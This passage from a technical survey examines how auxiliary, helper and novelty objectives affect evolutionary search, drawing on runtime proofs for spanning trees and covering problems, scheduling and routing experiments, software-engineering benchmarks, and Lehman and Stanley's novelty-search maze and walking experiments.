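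The pair works because each function rises along a path where the other is constant. On the path to 1111, the first function is constant, but the mirror function counts ones and rises at every step. The roles are reversed on the path to 0000, where the first function counts zeros. Off both paths, any gain in one function is a loss in the other, so the algorithm keeps strings with many zeros alongside strings with many ones and approaches both ends. Brockhoff and colleagues bound the time to reach the paths by order n² log n and the time to follow them by order n².

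This answers only part of the objection, by proving that a useful auxiliary objective doesn't have to be easy to maximise. The mirror function still counts ones on almost every string, so a search on it alone will usually pass through 1111 on its way to the path that starts at 0111. It therefore contains information about the first function's optimum, as the plain count of ones did. In both results the speed-up depends on a second score that leads towards the optimum where f does not, and neither proof includes a method for finding one.

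### Minimum spanning trees

Neumann and Wegener (2006), in *Minimum spanning trees made easier via multi-objective optimization*, had already proved that replacing the objective with two others can speed up the search for a minimum spanning tree. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points of a network. The network has n points and m possible links, and a string of m bits records which links are in the set.

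The single-objective version penalises sets of links that leave the network disconnected and otherwise minimises total cost. Suppose three points are joined by links that cost 1, 2 and 3, and the search has chosen the links that cost 2 and 3. Removing either link disconnects a point, and adding the third raises the cost, so the search rejects any change to a single link. To reach the best tree, it has to remove the link that costs 3 and add the one that costs 1 in the same mutation. In a network with m links, a particular swap takes on the order of m² tries.

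Neumann and Wegener instead minimise both the number of separate components and the total cost. Global SEMO then keeps the cheapest set it has found for each number of components. In the example, the empty set has three components and costs 0. Adding the link that costs 1 leaves two components, and then adding the link that costs 2 leaves one, at a total cost of 3. Each step is a single flip, and the search reaches the connected set through disconnected sets that the penalty would have eliminated.

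The general proof works the same way. Adding the lowest-weight link that joins two components of the lowest-weight set with i components always gives the lowest-weight set with i − 1. The algorithm picks the right parent about once in n steps and flips the right bit about once in m, and it needs n − 1 such stages. The total is at most order mn² steps, including the time to reach the empty set, provided that no link has a weight above 2ⁿ. The single-objective search needs order m² log n steps on the worst networks when weights are moderate.

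The two-objective bound is better only if the network has many links. When nearly every pair of points has a link, m is of order n², and the bounds are n⁴ for two objectives and n⁴ log n for one. When each point has only a few links, m is of order n, and they are n³ and n² log n, so the extra objective looks like a handicap. Because an upper bound can be far above the real time, Neumann and Wegener also ran experiments, with 100 runs of each algorithm on each kind of network. On complete networks, two objectives won at every size they tried. With 32 points and random costs, every two-objective run finished before every single-objective run. On sparse networks with 32 points or more, the single objective clearly won. The same second objective on the same problem can therefore help or hurt depending on the instance. (Standard algorithms for spanning trees are much faster than either search.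 The problem serves here as a test that mathematicians can analyse.)

### Covering problems

Friedrich, He and colleagues (2007), in *Approximating Covering Problems by Randomized Search Heuristics Using Multi-Objective Models*, proved that an added objective can help or harm the search on another textbook problem, vertex cover. The task is to choose as few points of a network as possible so that every link touches at least one chosen point. The single-objective search first minimises the number of uncovered links and uses the number of chosen points only to break ties. The two-objective search minimises both numbers under Pareto dominance.

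If every pair of points has a link, the smallest cover contains all points but one. The (1+1) EA finds such a cover in order n log n evaluations by adding points, while Global SEMO takes order n² log n. Choosing fewer points always leaves more links uncovered, so sets of different sizes are incomparable and Global SEMO's population grows to order n. Only the member with the most points is likely to produce a cover, and the algorithm picks it about once in n steps. The added objective therefore slows the search by a factor of n, because it removes the rankings that led the (1+1) EA to a cover.

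The result reverses if the points form two groups of unequal size, and each point is linked to every point in the other group but to none in its own. Suppose one group has three points and the other six. The three-point group is the best cover, but the six-point group is also a cover. If a single-objective search chooses all six first, it then drops any points it has chosen from the smaller group and is trapped. To escape, it must add all three points of the smaller group and remove at least three others in one mutation. In larger networks of this kind, the expected time for the (1+1) EA is exponential unless the smaller group is very small. Global SEMO needs at most order n² log n, because it keeps the empty set and can build the smaller group from there one point at a time. Each of these points covers more links than a point of the larger group would.

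The expected time can be exponential even when most runs succeed, because a small share of runs that almost never end is enough to raise the average that much. Friedrich and colleagues give exact odds for a simpler search that flips one bit at a time. It gets trapped with a probability equal to the smaller group's share of the points, which is one third in the example. The other two thirds of runs find the best cover, so restarting a few times could also solve this problem.

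Restarts do less to offset the advantage that Friedrich and colleagues proved for set cover, a more general problem in which the aim is to choose sets of minimum total weight that together contain m given elements. They proved that on every instance, Global SEMO finds a solution within a factor of order log m of the minimum weight in polynomial time. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The single-objective search has no such guarantee, and on some instances the solution it can expect to reach in polynomial time is arbitrarily bad.

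Global SEMO succeeds on these covering problems, as on spanning trees, because it can imitate a greedy algorithm, which starts with nothing and always adds the most useful piece. Pareto search can still do better than running the greedy algorithm directly. *On Constrained Boolean Pareto Optimization* (Qian, Yu and Zhou, 2015) gives a covering instance on which the greedy algorithm stops at a local optimum, while Pareto search finds the best solution in at most order n² log n steps. The paper also shows that, on a large class of covering problems, treating the constraint as a second objective reaches a good approximation exponentially faster than adding a penalty for violating it, which is a weighted sum.

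In *Computing minimum cuts by randomized search heuristics*, Neumann, Reichel and Skutella (2008) similarly studied the problem of finding the set of edges with the lowest total weight whose removal disconnects two points in a network. They showed that standard single-objective algorithms cannot solve some instances in reasonable time, but a version with two objectives solves them in expected polynomial time.

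*Analysis of Multitasking Pareto Optimization for Monotone Submodular Problems* (2026) studies choosing items under a budget when each extra item adds less value the more one already has. It proves that a single run of Global SEMO can handle several budgets and cost rules at once and reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value for each. The time bound depends on the largest possible population size, which is at most n + 1, so the bound is at most order n³.

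### Leaving a local optimum in constrained problems

The proofs so far each concern a particular problem. In *Helper and Equivalent Objectives*, Xu, He and Shang (2019) sought a more general result about constrained problems. They distinguish equivalent objectives, which have exactly the same best solutions as the constrained problem, from helper objectives, which have different ones. A simple equivalent objective scores a candidate by f, the function being optimized, if the candidate meets the constraints, and gives it an infinitely bad score otherwise. f without the constraints is usually a helper objective.

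The paper's worked example is to minimize x between −500 and 3000, when only values from 0 to 1000 and from 2000 to 3000 are allowed, so the answer is 0. Mutation changes x by less than 1 in either direction. A search that starts at 2000 and uses only an equivalent objective can never leave that point, because every smaller value within reach is forbidden and scores worse.

With x itself added as a helper objective, the algorithm keeps the best candidate on each objective. The helper's candidate moves down through the forbidden values by an average of a quarter of a unit per offspring and crosses the gap after about 4,000 offspring. At 1000 it re-enters the permitted region, where it also scores better than 2000 on the equivalent objective. Selection on the equivalent objective then leads the search to 0. The helper's candidate continues towards −500, which is forbidden, but the algorithm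 doesn't return that candidate.

The theorem compares two algorithms that use the same mutation, start from the same point and always keep the best candidates found. The first uses an equivalent objective alone and faces a "wide gap", where the expected time to reach anything better grows exponentially with the number of variables. The second adds helpers. Under conditions that Xu and colleagues argue always hold, the second algorithm's expected time to cross the gap is no longer than the first's. It is strictly shorter if a route through worse candidates has some chance of reaching the other side. The proof uses the fact that the second algorithm keeps everything the first would keep, and possibly more. The extra candidates can only add ways across, so the second algorithm is at least as likely as the first to have crossed by any given time.

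This is compatible with the vertex cover result, where extra candidates slowed Global SEMO by a factor of n, because the two proofs count time differently. Xu and colleagues count generations and assume that extra candidates take no attempts away from the others. Global SEMO makes one offspring per step, so each step spent on an extra candidate leaves one fewer for the rest. On a fixed budget of evaluations, a helper objective that creates no new path to the optimum can therefore still slow the search.

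The theorem also gives no estimate of the time saved. A strictly shorter time could still be exponential, and the abstract of an earlier version says only that helpers "may shorten" the expected time to leave a local optimum. The theorem does not cover methods that use helpers without an equivalent objective. Those methods also call for caution in practice, because if a search simply minimises f and the amount of constraint violation as two objectives, the Pareto front can be far larger than the solution set. In another of Xu and colleagues' examples, the constrained problem has one solution, but the front includes an interval of values that violate the constraint.

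Xu and colleagues' own algorithm combines the objectives in weighted sums and reduces the helper's weight to zero over the run. The weight can therefore be large early on, to help the search cross a gap, without distorting the final choice of answer. A fixed weight would have to do both. The algorithm ranked first of nine in a 2019 competition on constrained problems. It took its mutation and crossover operators from an earlier entrant that had ranked fourth, but it changed how those operators choose parents as well as the objectives, so its ranking does not test the theorem in isolation.

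### Time to the front and time to the answer

Many of these proofs measure the time until the population contains a candidate for every point on the Pareto front. A user with a single task needs only the candidate with the best f. For spanning trees, the front has n points and the user needs one of them, so the bound may include a lot of time spent finding the others. When Neumann and Wegener compared the algorithms in experiments, they measured the time until the first minimum spanning tree was found.

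Whether a search is timed until it finds the whole front or only until it finds the answer matters more for slowdowns than for speed-ups. A search that finds the whole front quickly has also found the answer quickly, but one that takes exponential time to complete the front might have found the answer early and be missing only points of no interest. The slowdown from adding the number of zeros to the plateau function is real, because the missing point is the optimum itself. The slowdown on the complete network is also real, because Friedrich and colleagues timed the search only until it found a cover.

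Global SEMO is also much simpler than the algorithms engineers use. It has no crossover and no limit on its population, and it produces one offspring at a time. An algorithm with a fixed population size might discard the intermediate solutions that a proof depends on. Mathematicians have begun to close this gap by extending runtime analysis to quality-diversity search, which keeps the best candidate of each of many kinds, and to algorithms that learn which auxiliary objective to use. *Hot off the Press* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) summarises proofs for several widely used multi-objective algorithms on the problem of choosing a subset of items, and reports that many earlier results for simple algorithms carry over to them.

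## Tests of helper objectives in scheduling, routing and software engineering

The proofs concern the time needed to reach the optimum, but engineers usually stop a search after a set number of evaluations or amount of computing time. Experiments under these conditions compare the best value of f each method reaches, so they can detect small improvements as well as escapes from a trap.

### Splitting one objective into two

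According to Jensen's *Helper-Objectives* (2004), Louis and Rawlins found in 1993 that a genetic algorithm solved a deceptive problem more easily with Pareto selection than with standard selection. Knowles, Watson and Corne developed the idea in 2001 by splitting objectives that are sums of two parts, A + B, into separate objectives A and B.

A test function called hierarchical if-and-only-if rewards blocks of matching bits. In a string of four bits, each bit earns one point, each half earns two more if its bits match, and the whole string earns four more if all its bits match. The string 0011 scores 8. Flipping any one bit lowers the score to 6, so 0011 is a local optimum, although 0000 and 1111 score 12.

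If the points from zeros and the points from ones are counted separately, the string 0011 scores (4, 4) and its neighbour 0111 scores (1, 5). Neither dominates the other, so a search that rejects only dominated steps can move to 0111, and from there to 1111 at (0, 12). A candidate is stuck only if no small change improves either part, which is stricter than being stuck on the sum.

Knowles and colleagues also tested the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. They picked two cities and split the tour's length into the distance from the first to the second and the distance back. On both problems, searches with the split objective outperformed comparable searches with the original one, though the travelling salesman instances were small.

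Jensen points out a flaw in this split when distances are the same in both directions. The same tour can then be written forwards or backwards, and reversing it swaps the two scores. The algorithm treats the two versions as different candidates that it cannot rank, which makes duplicates harder to remove.

*Multi-objectivization Via Decomposition* uses the term "complete decomposition" for designs like this one, where the parts together cover the whole original objective, f, and selection no longer uses f directly. The alternative is to keep f and add something to it.

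### Job-shop scheduling

Jensen kept f and added helper objectives. His main test was job-shop scheduling, in which each job visits several machines in a fixed order and each machine handles one job at a time. He minimised total flow time, the sum of the times at which the jobs finish.

Each helper was the finishing time of one job. Suppose schedule A finishes two jobs at times 2 and 5, for a total of 7, and schedule B finishes them at times 5 and 3, for a total of 8. A has the better total, but if the second job's finishing time is a helper, neither schedule dominates the other, so B has a better chance of becoming a parent. Crossover might then combine A's early finish for the first job with B's early finish for the second, giving a total of 5.

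Jensen used NSGA-II, a popular multi-objective genetic algorithm with a fixed population size. It puts the non-dominated candidates in a first front, the candidates dominated only by members of the first front in a second, and so on. It selects parents through tournaments between two candidates. The candidate from the better front wins, or the one in the less crowded region if both come from the same front. Parents and offspring then compete for places in the next generation.

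The baseline was a traditional genetic algorithm that scored schedules by total flow time alone. It used the same encoding, crossover and mutation operators, but Jensen tuned its population size and crossover rate separately. He gave both algorithms equal processor time instead of equal evaluations, because sorting candidates into fronts takes time that the traditional algorithm can use to evaluate more schedules. He ran each algorithm 500 times on each of 24 problem instances with 10 to 50 jobs.

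| Helpers in use at once | Average total flow time above the best known | Evaluations completed, relative to the traditional algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| None (traditional algorithm) | 7.03% | 100% |
| 1 | 6.45% | 95.5% |
| 2 | 7.45% | 88.6% |
| 3 | 9.93% | 83.5% |
| One for every job | 16.70% | 74.5% |

Using one helper at a time gave a better average than the traditional algorithm on 20 of the 24 instances, and the difference was statistically significant on 16. The traditional algorithm was significantly better on three. The best known values are the best results from Jensen's own experiments, so the percentages do not measure the distance to the true optimum.

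The gain from one helper is modest, and some of it may come from a difference in how the two algorithms replace the population. The traditional algorithm protects only its best schedule from replacement, while NSGA-II lets every parent compete with the offspring. Running NSGA-II on total flow time alone would have separated the two effects, but Jensen did not do this. The comparison between one, two, three and all helpers avoids this problem because it uses the same algorithm throughout.

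### How many helpers to use, and when to change them

Extra helpers did harm because they made too many schedules incomparable, an effect Brockhoff and colleagues analysed in theory. With a helper for every job, all 100 members of the population were on the first front on average throughout the run, so selection depended almost entirely on crowding.

Two helpers beat one on five instances. About a third of the way through the run, the first front was already larger with one helper than with two on all five. It contained many identical schedules, which mated with each other and produced more copies. Jensen therefore tried deleting schedules at random whenever more than two had the same scores. This reduced the one-helper average from 6.45% to 6.14%, and the improved one-helper version also beat two helpers on those five instances. Replacing one parent when both had identical scores reduced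 the average to 6.25%, and doing both reduced it to 6.07%. Simply controlling duplicates therefore brought most of the improvement that the helper had brought.

A run can still use many helpers if it uses them in turn. If a run lasts T seconds and has H helpers, with h in use at any moment, each helper gets

D = hT/H

seconds. For an instance with 20 jobs, a four-second run and one helper at a time, D is 0.2 seconds. Jensen gave each helper one unbroken period because he expected good partial schedules to need time to form, and he put the helpers in random order because he had no basis for choosing a better one. Each change of helper made the first front shrink suddenly, after which it grew again until the next change.

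He left open when to change helpers, though his travelling salesman experiments give a hint. On an instance with 439 cities, he tried 2 to 40 helpers per run, using one at a time, and 8 to 12 worked best. Since the helpers share the run equally, this means changing after about a tenth of the run. But runs with more helpers also have a greater variety of them, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

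### The travelling salesman problem

For the travelling salesman problem, Jensen designed a helper objective that gives the same score to a tour and its reverse. He picked a random half of the cities and, for each city, added up the lengths of the two links that meet at it. Every algorithm in the comparison also improved each tour with a standard local search, which swaps pairs of links as long as this shortens the tour.

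The gain was larger than in job-shop scheduling. On the 36 instances where the results differed, tours averaged 1.44% above the optimum with the traditional algorithm and 0.86% with the one-helper algorithm. On one instance with 1,083 cities, the excess fell from 3.25% to 1.65%. Deleting duplicates helped on many of the smaller instances but raised the overall average to 0.95%, so a setting that works well in scheduling may not carry over to routing. Jensen notes that a competitive genetic algorithm for this problem needs a stronger local search than the simple one he used, so the experiment compares two genetic algorithms rather than testing helpers against the best available solvers.

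In a preliminary study, Jensen tried the job-shop helpers on makespan, the time when the last job finishes, and they brought no benefit. This is probably because finishing any job earlier helps lower total flow time, but affects makespan only if that job would have finished last. Jensen says his own helpers came from "clever guesswork and intuition" and that no method exists for finding good ones.

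Results of this kind can also depend on how the software is implemented. Buzdalov, Petrova and Buzdalova (2014), in *NSGA-II Implementation Details May Influence Quality of Solutions*, rebuilt another team's job-shop method with a sorting procedure that correctly handles candidates with equal scores. Ties are common in scheduling, so the way they are handled affects which candidates are selected, and this can be mistaken for the effect of a helper objective.

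### Ignoring the direction of the auxiliary objective

Under plain Pareto selection, a candidate gains protection by having a good value of a, even if its f is poor. Meta multi-objectivization, which Chen and Li developed with colleagues for tuning software settings, removes this preference. If f is to be minimised, the search applies Pareto dominance to two new objectives:

g₁ = f + wa and g₂ = f − wa

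A high value of a worsens g₁ and improves g₂ by the same amount, so neither high nor low values have an overall advantage. The two conditions for dominance together mean that one candidate dominates another if it is better on f by at least w times the absolute difference in a. A candidate that is slightly worse on f can therefore survive if its a differs enough, but not if its a is the same.

In the row of six, the task rewards are 1, 3, 2, 1, 5 and 4, and f is now maximised, which leaves the rule the same. With w = 1.5, position 2 is ahead of position 3 by one point of f, but the difference in a counts for 1.5, so position 2 doesn't dominate position 3. Likewise, position 3 doesn't dominate position 4. A search that rejects only dominated steps can therefore cross the valley to position 5, which is four points ahead of position 4 and dominates it. The search can still cross if the positions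 are numbered from the right, which kept it trapped under plain Pareto selection. The weight still matters, because at w = 1 position 2 dominates position 3.

The drawback is that the search can't follow *a* even when *a* leads to the optimum. On the plateau version of the row, candidates with equal *f* and different *a* never dominate each other, so the search wanders. Plain Pareto selection with a well-chosen *a* would move the search straight across the plateau, as in the faster of Brockhoff and colleagues' two cases.

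Chuan and colleagues prove that the method also fails if a is a linear function of f. In their example, a = 2f + 10, w is 1, and lower values are better:

| Candidate | f | a | f + a | f − a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 | 14 | 16 | −12 |
| x₂ | 4 | 18 | 22 | −14 |

Candidate x₁ is better on both f and a, yet neither candidate dominates the other under the transformed scores. Because the difference in a is always twice the difference in f, no candidate can ever be far enough ahead to dominate another, and the search loses all pressure towards better f.

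A shallower slope causes the opposite problem. If a = 5 − 0.5f, candidates with f of 2 and 4 have transformed scores of (6, −2) and (7, 1), so the first dominates. Because the difference in a is always half the difference in f, the candidate with better f always wins, as it would in a search without a. Changing w only turns one of these failures into the other. The helper a can be useful only if its relationship to f varies from one pair of candidates to another.

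### Nine software engineering problems

Chuan and colleagues tested meta multi-objectivization on nine problems comprising 212 cases, running each method ten times on each case. The problems range from choosing features for a software release to scheduling staff. The limit on evaluations per search ranged from 400 to 100,000, depending on the problem. Both the plain and the meta version used NSGA-II.

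The plain version used one auxiliary objective per problem, a natural second property such as cost. The meta version used the same property in one set of runs, and Chuan and colleagues also tried it with six others:

- the reciprocal of f
- f with random noise added
- how long a candidate has survived
- f plus a penalty for features associated with local optima
- how sparsely populated a candidate's region is
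- novelty, here the average distance from neighbouring candidates

They then picked the best of the seven for each case. This version ranked best in 198 cases, counting ties, and the plain version ranked worst in 160.

The next table gives the average results, scaled so that 0 is the best value of f that any compared method returned for a case and 1 is the worst.

| Problem | Cases | f | Natural a | Plain, natural a | Meta, natural a | Meta, best of seven |
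|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next release | 17 | Client profit | Development cost | 0.703 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Configuration tuning | 26 | One system property, such as run time | Another, such as processor load | 0.390 | 0.379 | 0.199 |
| Effort estimation | 15 | Prediction error | Uncertainty of the prediction | 0.281 | 0.411 | 0.277 |
| Defect prediction | 40 | Accuracy | Number of features | 0.569 | 0.555 | 0.443 |
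| Product-line testing | 21 | Coverage | Number of products tested | 0.655 | 0.278 | 0.242 |
| Project scheduling | 18 | Duration | Cost | 0.841 | 0.015 | 0.013 |
| Library migration | 35 | Similarity to the old library | Number of replacements | 0.505 | 0.201 | 0.165 |
| Workflow scheduling | 20 | Duration | Cost | 0.517 | 0.130 | 0.096 |
| Web service composition | 20 | Throughput or latency | The other of the two | 0.665 | 0.412 | 0.337 |

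### How much of the gain comes from the method

The headline comparison is uneven because the meta version had seven auxiliary objectives to choose from and the plain version had one, a difference Chuan and colleagues acknowledge. They also picked the best of the seven for each case after seeing the results. An engineer doing the same would have to run all seven searches, which takes seven times as many evaluations as running one. The best of seven noisy averages is also partly the result of luck, so its lead would probably shrink in new runs.

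In defect prediction, the search maximises accuracy on training data, but the final results come from separate test data. Choosing an auxiliary objective based on those results uses information an engineer would not have when setting up the search.

It is fairer to compare the two columns with the same natural auxiliary objective. The meta version still does much better on six of the nine problems. Averaged over all nine, the score falls from 0.570 for the plain version to 0.266 for the meta version with the same a, and to 0.198 with the best of seven. About four fifths of the total improvement therefore remains when both versions use the same a.

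The plain version did worst on project scheduling and next release, where the natural auxiliary objective is cost. Much of its search probably went to cheap plans that took too long or earned too little. On configuration tuning and defect prediction, the two versions performed almost equally well. The plain version did better on effort estimation, which Chuan and colleagues attribute to a strong, nearly linear agreement between a and f. The meta version performs poorly under such agreement, as their proof predicts, while both measures guide the plain version's search in much the same direction.

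None of this shows how well the plain version would have done with its own best auxiliary objective. The study also lacks a control run of NSGA-II with f alone, as do Jensen's experiments.

Chuan and colleagues compared the best-of-seven version with specialised optimisers that don't use auxiliary objectives. The best-of-seven version ranked best in 167 of the 212 cases, counting ties. The specialised optimisers did better on two problems, effort estimation and web service composition. On web service composition, they ranked best in 17 of 20 cases, against six for the meta version. Chuan and colleagues explain that these two problems have smoother landscapes, so help in escaping local optima offers less benefit, and that the specialised optimisers were already close to the global optimum.

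The specialised optimisers varied in quality. They date from 2012 to 2026, and some originally combined several objectives, so Chuan and colleagues had to run them on f alone. For effort estimation and library migration, the specialised optimiser was a genetic algorithm, so these two problems come closest in the study to a test without any helper. The genetic algorithm ranked best more often on effort estimation, in nine cases against six, and the meta version ranked best more often on library migration, in 24 cases against 15.

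### No auxiliary objective won everywhere

Development cost was the best of the seven auxiliary objectives in 94% of next-release cases. But the number of features, the natural property for defect prediction, was never the best. On the other eight problems, the objective that was most often the best ranked first in 19% to 62.5% of cases.

The 19% figure corresponds to five of the 26 configuration-tuning cases. If none of the seven auxiliary objectives won more than five cases, at least six must have won at least one. The winners must therefore include added noise, survival time or both, and neither adds any information to f about which settings make software faster. An auxiliary objective can apparently help just by loosening selection, without guiding the search in any particular direction.

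But if the seven hardly differed, chance would also spread the wins about this evenly, giving each about 14%. Ten runs per case may be too few to separate real differences from luck, which matters for any tool that tries to predict the winner.

### Choosing an auxiliary objective during the search

Jensen suggested choosing helpers adaptively, perhaps by monitoring the size of the first front. Petrova, Buzdalova and Buzdalov developed an adaptive method for the same kind of scheduling problem in *Improved Helper-Objective Optimization Strategy for Job-Shop Scheduling Problem* (2013).

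Another line of work uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which action to take. Petrova and Buzdalova studied a learner that keeps a table with an estimated value for each objective in each state, where the state is usually the current value of f. The learner picks the objective with the highest estimate, then updates that estimate using the change in f and the estimates for the new state.

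The learner can go wrong on a plateau, where many different candidates belong to the same state. If an auxiliary objective is harmful at one end of the plateau, the learner gives it a low value and stops choosing it. It may then never try that objective at the other end, where it would help.

To prevent this, Petrova and Buzdalova made 10% of the learner's picks random. They averaged each result over 1,000 runs. When the learner used a single state for the whole run and never picked at random, none of the algorithms they tested reached the optimum. With random picks and learning from rejected offspring, the single-state version beat a search on f alone on LeadingOnes, which counts the ones before the first zero. It only matched the search on f alone on a third function, where the auxiliary objectives reward moves that can be wrong for some bits, so learning to ignore bad objectives can prevent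 harm but can't make up for the lack of a useful one.

Bendahi and colleagues changed the reward so that the learner also drops objectives that have stopped helping. The learner receives the increase in whichever objective it chose, instead of the change in f. It receives a penalty if the search accepts a step that leaves the chosen objective unchanged.

They analysed this method on Jump, where f is zero both for strings with very few ones and in the gap before the optimum. RightBridge again leads the search across the gap, and a second auxiliary objective, LeftBridge, leads it across the first flat region. In the earlier 20-bit example, LeftBridge equals the number of ones up to 4 and is zero after that.

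The two flat regions have the same f, so the learner cannot distinguish them. If the search starts with no ones, the learner comes to favor LeftBridge, which rises as the string gains ones. In the second flat region, LeftBridge is zero everywhere. Each step there brings a penalty, which lowers the learner's estimate for LeftBridge until the learner tries another objective. RightBridge rises with every additional one and earns a positive reward, so the learner switches to it.

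Bendahi and colleagues prove that the average running time is of order n²/ℓ² + n log n, where n is the number of bits and ℓ is the size of the gap. The best earlier bound for this kind of method was n² log n/ℓ, and the earlier method also had to restart after some mistakes. For 1,000 bits and a gap of ten, the new formula gives about 17,000 and the earlier one about 690,000, ignoring constant factors.

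The theorem requires the penalty to lie in a certain range. It is sufficient for the learner to give future rewards almost no weight, at most 1/(n + 1) relative to immediate ones. The learner therefore follows whichever objective gives an immediate reward. This succeeds on Jump because the designers supplied two auxiliary objectives that together lead across both flat regions. If a helpful objective had to lead through a stretch with no immediate gain, the same penalty could make the learner abandon it too early.

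### Predicting the best choice before the search

L2RAC, a tool by Chuan and colleagues, recommends an auxiliary objective before the search starts. It evaluates 1,000 sampled candidates from a new case and calculates 25 statistics, including how strongly f correlates with each possible a, how many candidates dominate others under the transformed scores, and how uneven the landscape is. A model trained on other cases of the same problem then ranks the seven auxiliary objectives.

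L2RAC was tested by leaving out one case at a time, training on the rest and comparing the predicted order of auxiliary objectives with the true one. Its top recommendation scored 1 if it was the true best and received partial credit if it was a good alternative. L2RAC averaged 0.76, compared with about 0.56 for random guessing. Because of the partial credit, 0.76 does not mean that the tool was right 76% of the time. Always recommending the auxiliary objective with the best overall record averaged 0.68, but it beat L2RAC on project scheduling, 0.83 to 0.77.

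The top recommendation was significantly better than guessing on eight of the nine problems, which is evidence that the best choice usually depends on measurable features of a case. The exception was configuration tuning, where the wins were spread evenly. This fits the suspicion that luck partly decided the winner there.

L2RAC takes much less time to use than trying all seven auxiliary objectives. For one workflow-scheduling case, it took under six hours, compared with about 270 hours for trying them all. For all 20 cases together, it took 11.5 days, including one training run, compared with 58.7 days. But its training data consist of full results for all seven auxiliary objectives on the other cases, which Chuan and colleagues reused from their main experiment. The 11.5 days cannot include that work, because collecting results for 19 of the 20 cases would take most of the 58.7 days. L2RAC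 therefore saves time only for someone who already has such results, or who expects enough new cases of the same problem to make up for the time spent collecting them.

The evaluation also measures how well L2RAC ranks the auxiliary objectives, not the quality of the final solutions when a search uses those rankings. The version that earned the 198 first places always used the best of the seven objectives, while a search relying on L2RAC would sometimes use another.

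## Searching for novelty instead of task reward

In all the methods so far, the task reward f affects which candidates reproduce. Novelty search instead selects candidates only for behaving differently from earlier ones, and uses the task only to check whether a candidate has succeeded. Lehman and Stanley introduced the method in 2008 in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* and extended the experiments in *Abandoning Objectives*.

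### The novelty score

The designer first chooses a behaviour descriptor, the numbers that summarise what a candidate does. For a robot in a maze, Lehman and Stanley used the two coordinates of the place where it ends up. The novelty of a candidate x is its average distance to the k nearest behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier candidates:

ρ(x) = [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)] / k

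Here μ₁ is the nearest behaviour, μ₂ the second nearest, and so on. More recently, *Novelty-Based Generation of Continuous Landscapes with Diverse Local Optima Networks* (2026) used the formula to generate varied test problems.

In the earlier row of six positions, let the behaviour be the position and k = 2. If the population and archive contain behaviours at positions 1, 2, 2 and 3, a new candidate at position 2 has a novelty of 0, because two others already behave identically. A candidate at position 4 is one step from position 3 and two steps from position 2, so its novelty is 1.5. Novelty search therefore ranks position 4 above the local optimum at position 2, even though f is only 1 at position 4 and 3 at position 2. Numbering the positions from the right doesn't change these distances, so it cannot trap the search as it did under Pareto selection.

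A behaviour becomes less novel as the search fills in the space around it. A theoretical paper, *Novelty search*, points out that the same candidate can therefore score differently in different generations, and argues that in the long run the method behaves like uniform random search. Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020) add that the search is uniform over behaviours. Trying random controllers is very different, because many of them may drive into the same nearby wall.

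### One run of the algorithm

Lehman and Stanley combined the novelty score with NEAT, an algorithm that evolves neural networks by starting with small ones and occasionally adding neurons and connections. A run in the maze goes as follows:

1. Create 250 small networks, let each one steer the robot for 400 time steps, and record where the robot ends up.
2. Give each network a novelty score, using the 15 nearest behaviours.
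3. Put a network's behaviour in the permanent archive if its novelty exceeds a threshold, initially 3.0. Every behaviour also has a 0.1% chance of entering regardless of its score.
4. Breed from networks with high novelty, and let the offspring replace existing members of the population one at a time.
5. Stop when a robot finishes within five units of the goal, or after 250,000 evaluations.

The threshold drops by 5% if 2,500 evaluations pass without a new entry, and rises by 20% if more than four behaviours enter in that time.

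The archive discourages the search from returning to places it has already left. *BR-NS* (2021) warns that a poorly chosen limit on the archive's size can make the search cycle through the same behaviours. However, Lehman and Stanley capped the archive at 250 entries in the harder of their two mazes, and the search still solved the maze in all 40 runs.

### The maze experiments

The robot has six sensors that measure the distance to the nearest obstacle and four that detect the rough direction of the goal. For the comparison runs, the task reward was 300 minus the straight-line distance from the robot's final position to the goal.

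Both mazes have dead ends that come close to the goal but don't reach it. In the medium maze, the robot can earn more reward than it would in a dead end by following only part of the correct route. The hard maze is more deceptive because the correct route first leads through areas much farther from the goal than the dead ends.

Lehman and Stanley ran each method 40 times on each maze, with the same NEAT settings throughout:

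| Selection by | Medium maze solved | Average evaluations | Hard maze solved | Average evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 39 of 40 | 35,109 |
| Task reward | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 3 of 40 | – |
| Nothing (random) | 21 of 40 | – | 4 of 40 | – |

Loosening selection does not by itself explain the result here, although it seemed to be the only reason some auxiliary objectives helped in the software engineering tests. The control runs, which used random selection, solved the hard maze only four times, and selection on f did no better.

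The result depends on how f measures distance. If f used the length of the shortest path through the maze instead of a straight line, the dead ends would score badly and each stretch of the correct route would score better than the last. That reward requires a map of the maze, which a designer may not have. Still, the experiment tests only one reward, which is natural but misleading, and a better one might have done as well as novelty.

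### The walking experiment

In the second experiment, a simulated two-legged robot had 15 seconds to walk as far as possible. Its only inputs were two sensors that detected whether each foot touched the ground. The task reward was the square of the distance travelled. This reward is deceptive early in the search because falling forwards can earn some of it, while a controller that begins to swing the robot's legs rhythmically may fall sooner and earn less.

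The behaviour descriptor recorded the robot's displacement once a second. Across 50 runs of each method, the best walkers from novelty search travelled 4.04 metres on average, against 2.88 metres with the task reward. The longest walk was 13.7 metres with novelty search and 6.8 metres with the task reward. About 80% of the novelty runs found a rhythmic gait, whereas more than 40% of the reward runs settled on gaits of fewer than four steps.

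The advantage is smaller than in the hard maze, and this descriptor agrees closely with f. Once the archive contains many ways of falling near the start, the unexplored region is farther out, where the reward is also higher. Lehman and Stanley also squared the displacements before summing the squared differences between robots. For a single reading in one direction, the difference between 0 and 1 metre therefore counts as 1, and that between 4 and 5 metres as (25 − 16)², or 81. Long walks count as far more novel than short ones, so the descriptor favours distance even though the search never uses f.

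### The argument that objectives mislead

In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011), Lehman and Stanley turn these results into a general argument:

1. A task reward usually measures how close a candidate is to the goal, or how much it resembles it.
2. The stepping stones to an ambitious goal often do not resemble the goal. Humans descend from flatworms, for instance, but look nothing like them.
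3. Selecting for resemblance therefore discards the stepping stones and leads to local optima, and this gets worse as goals become more ambitious.
4. Techniques that preserve diversity or extract more information from the same reward do not fix a reward that points the wrong way.
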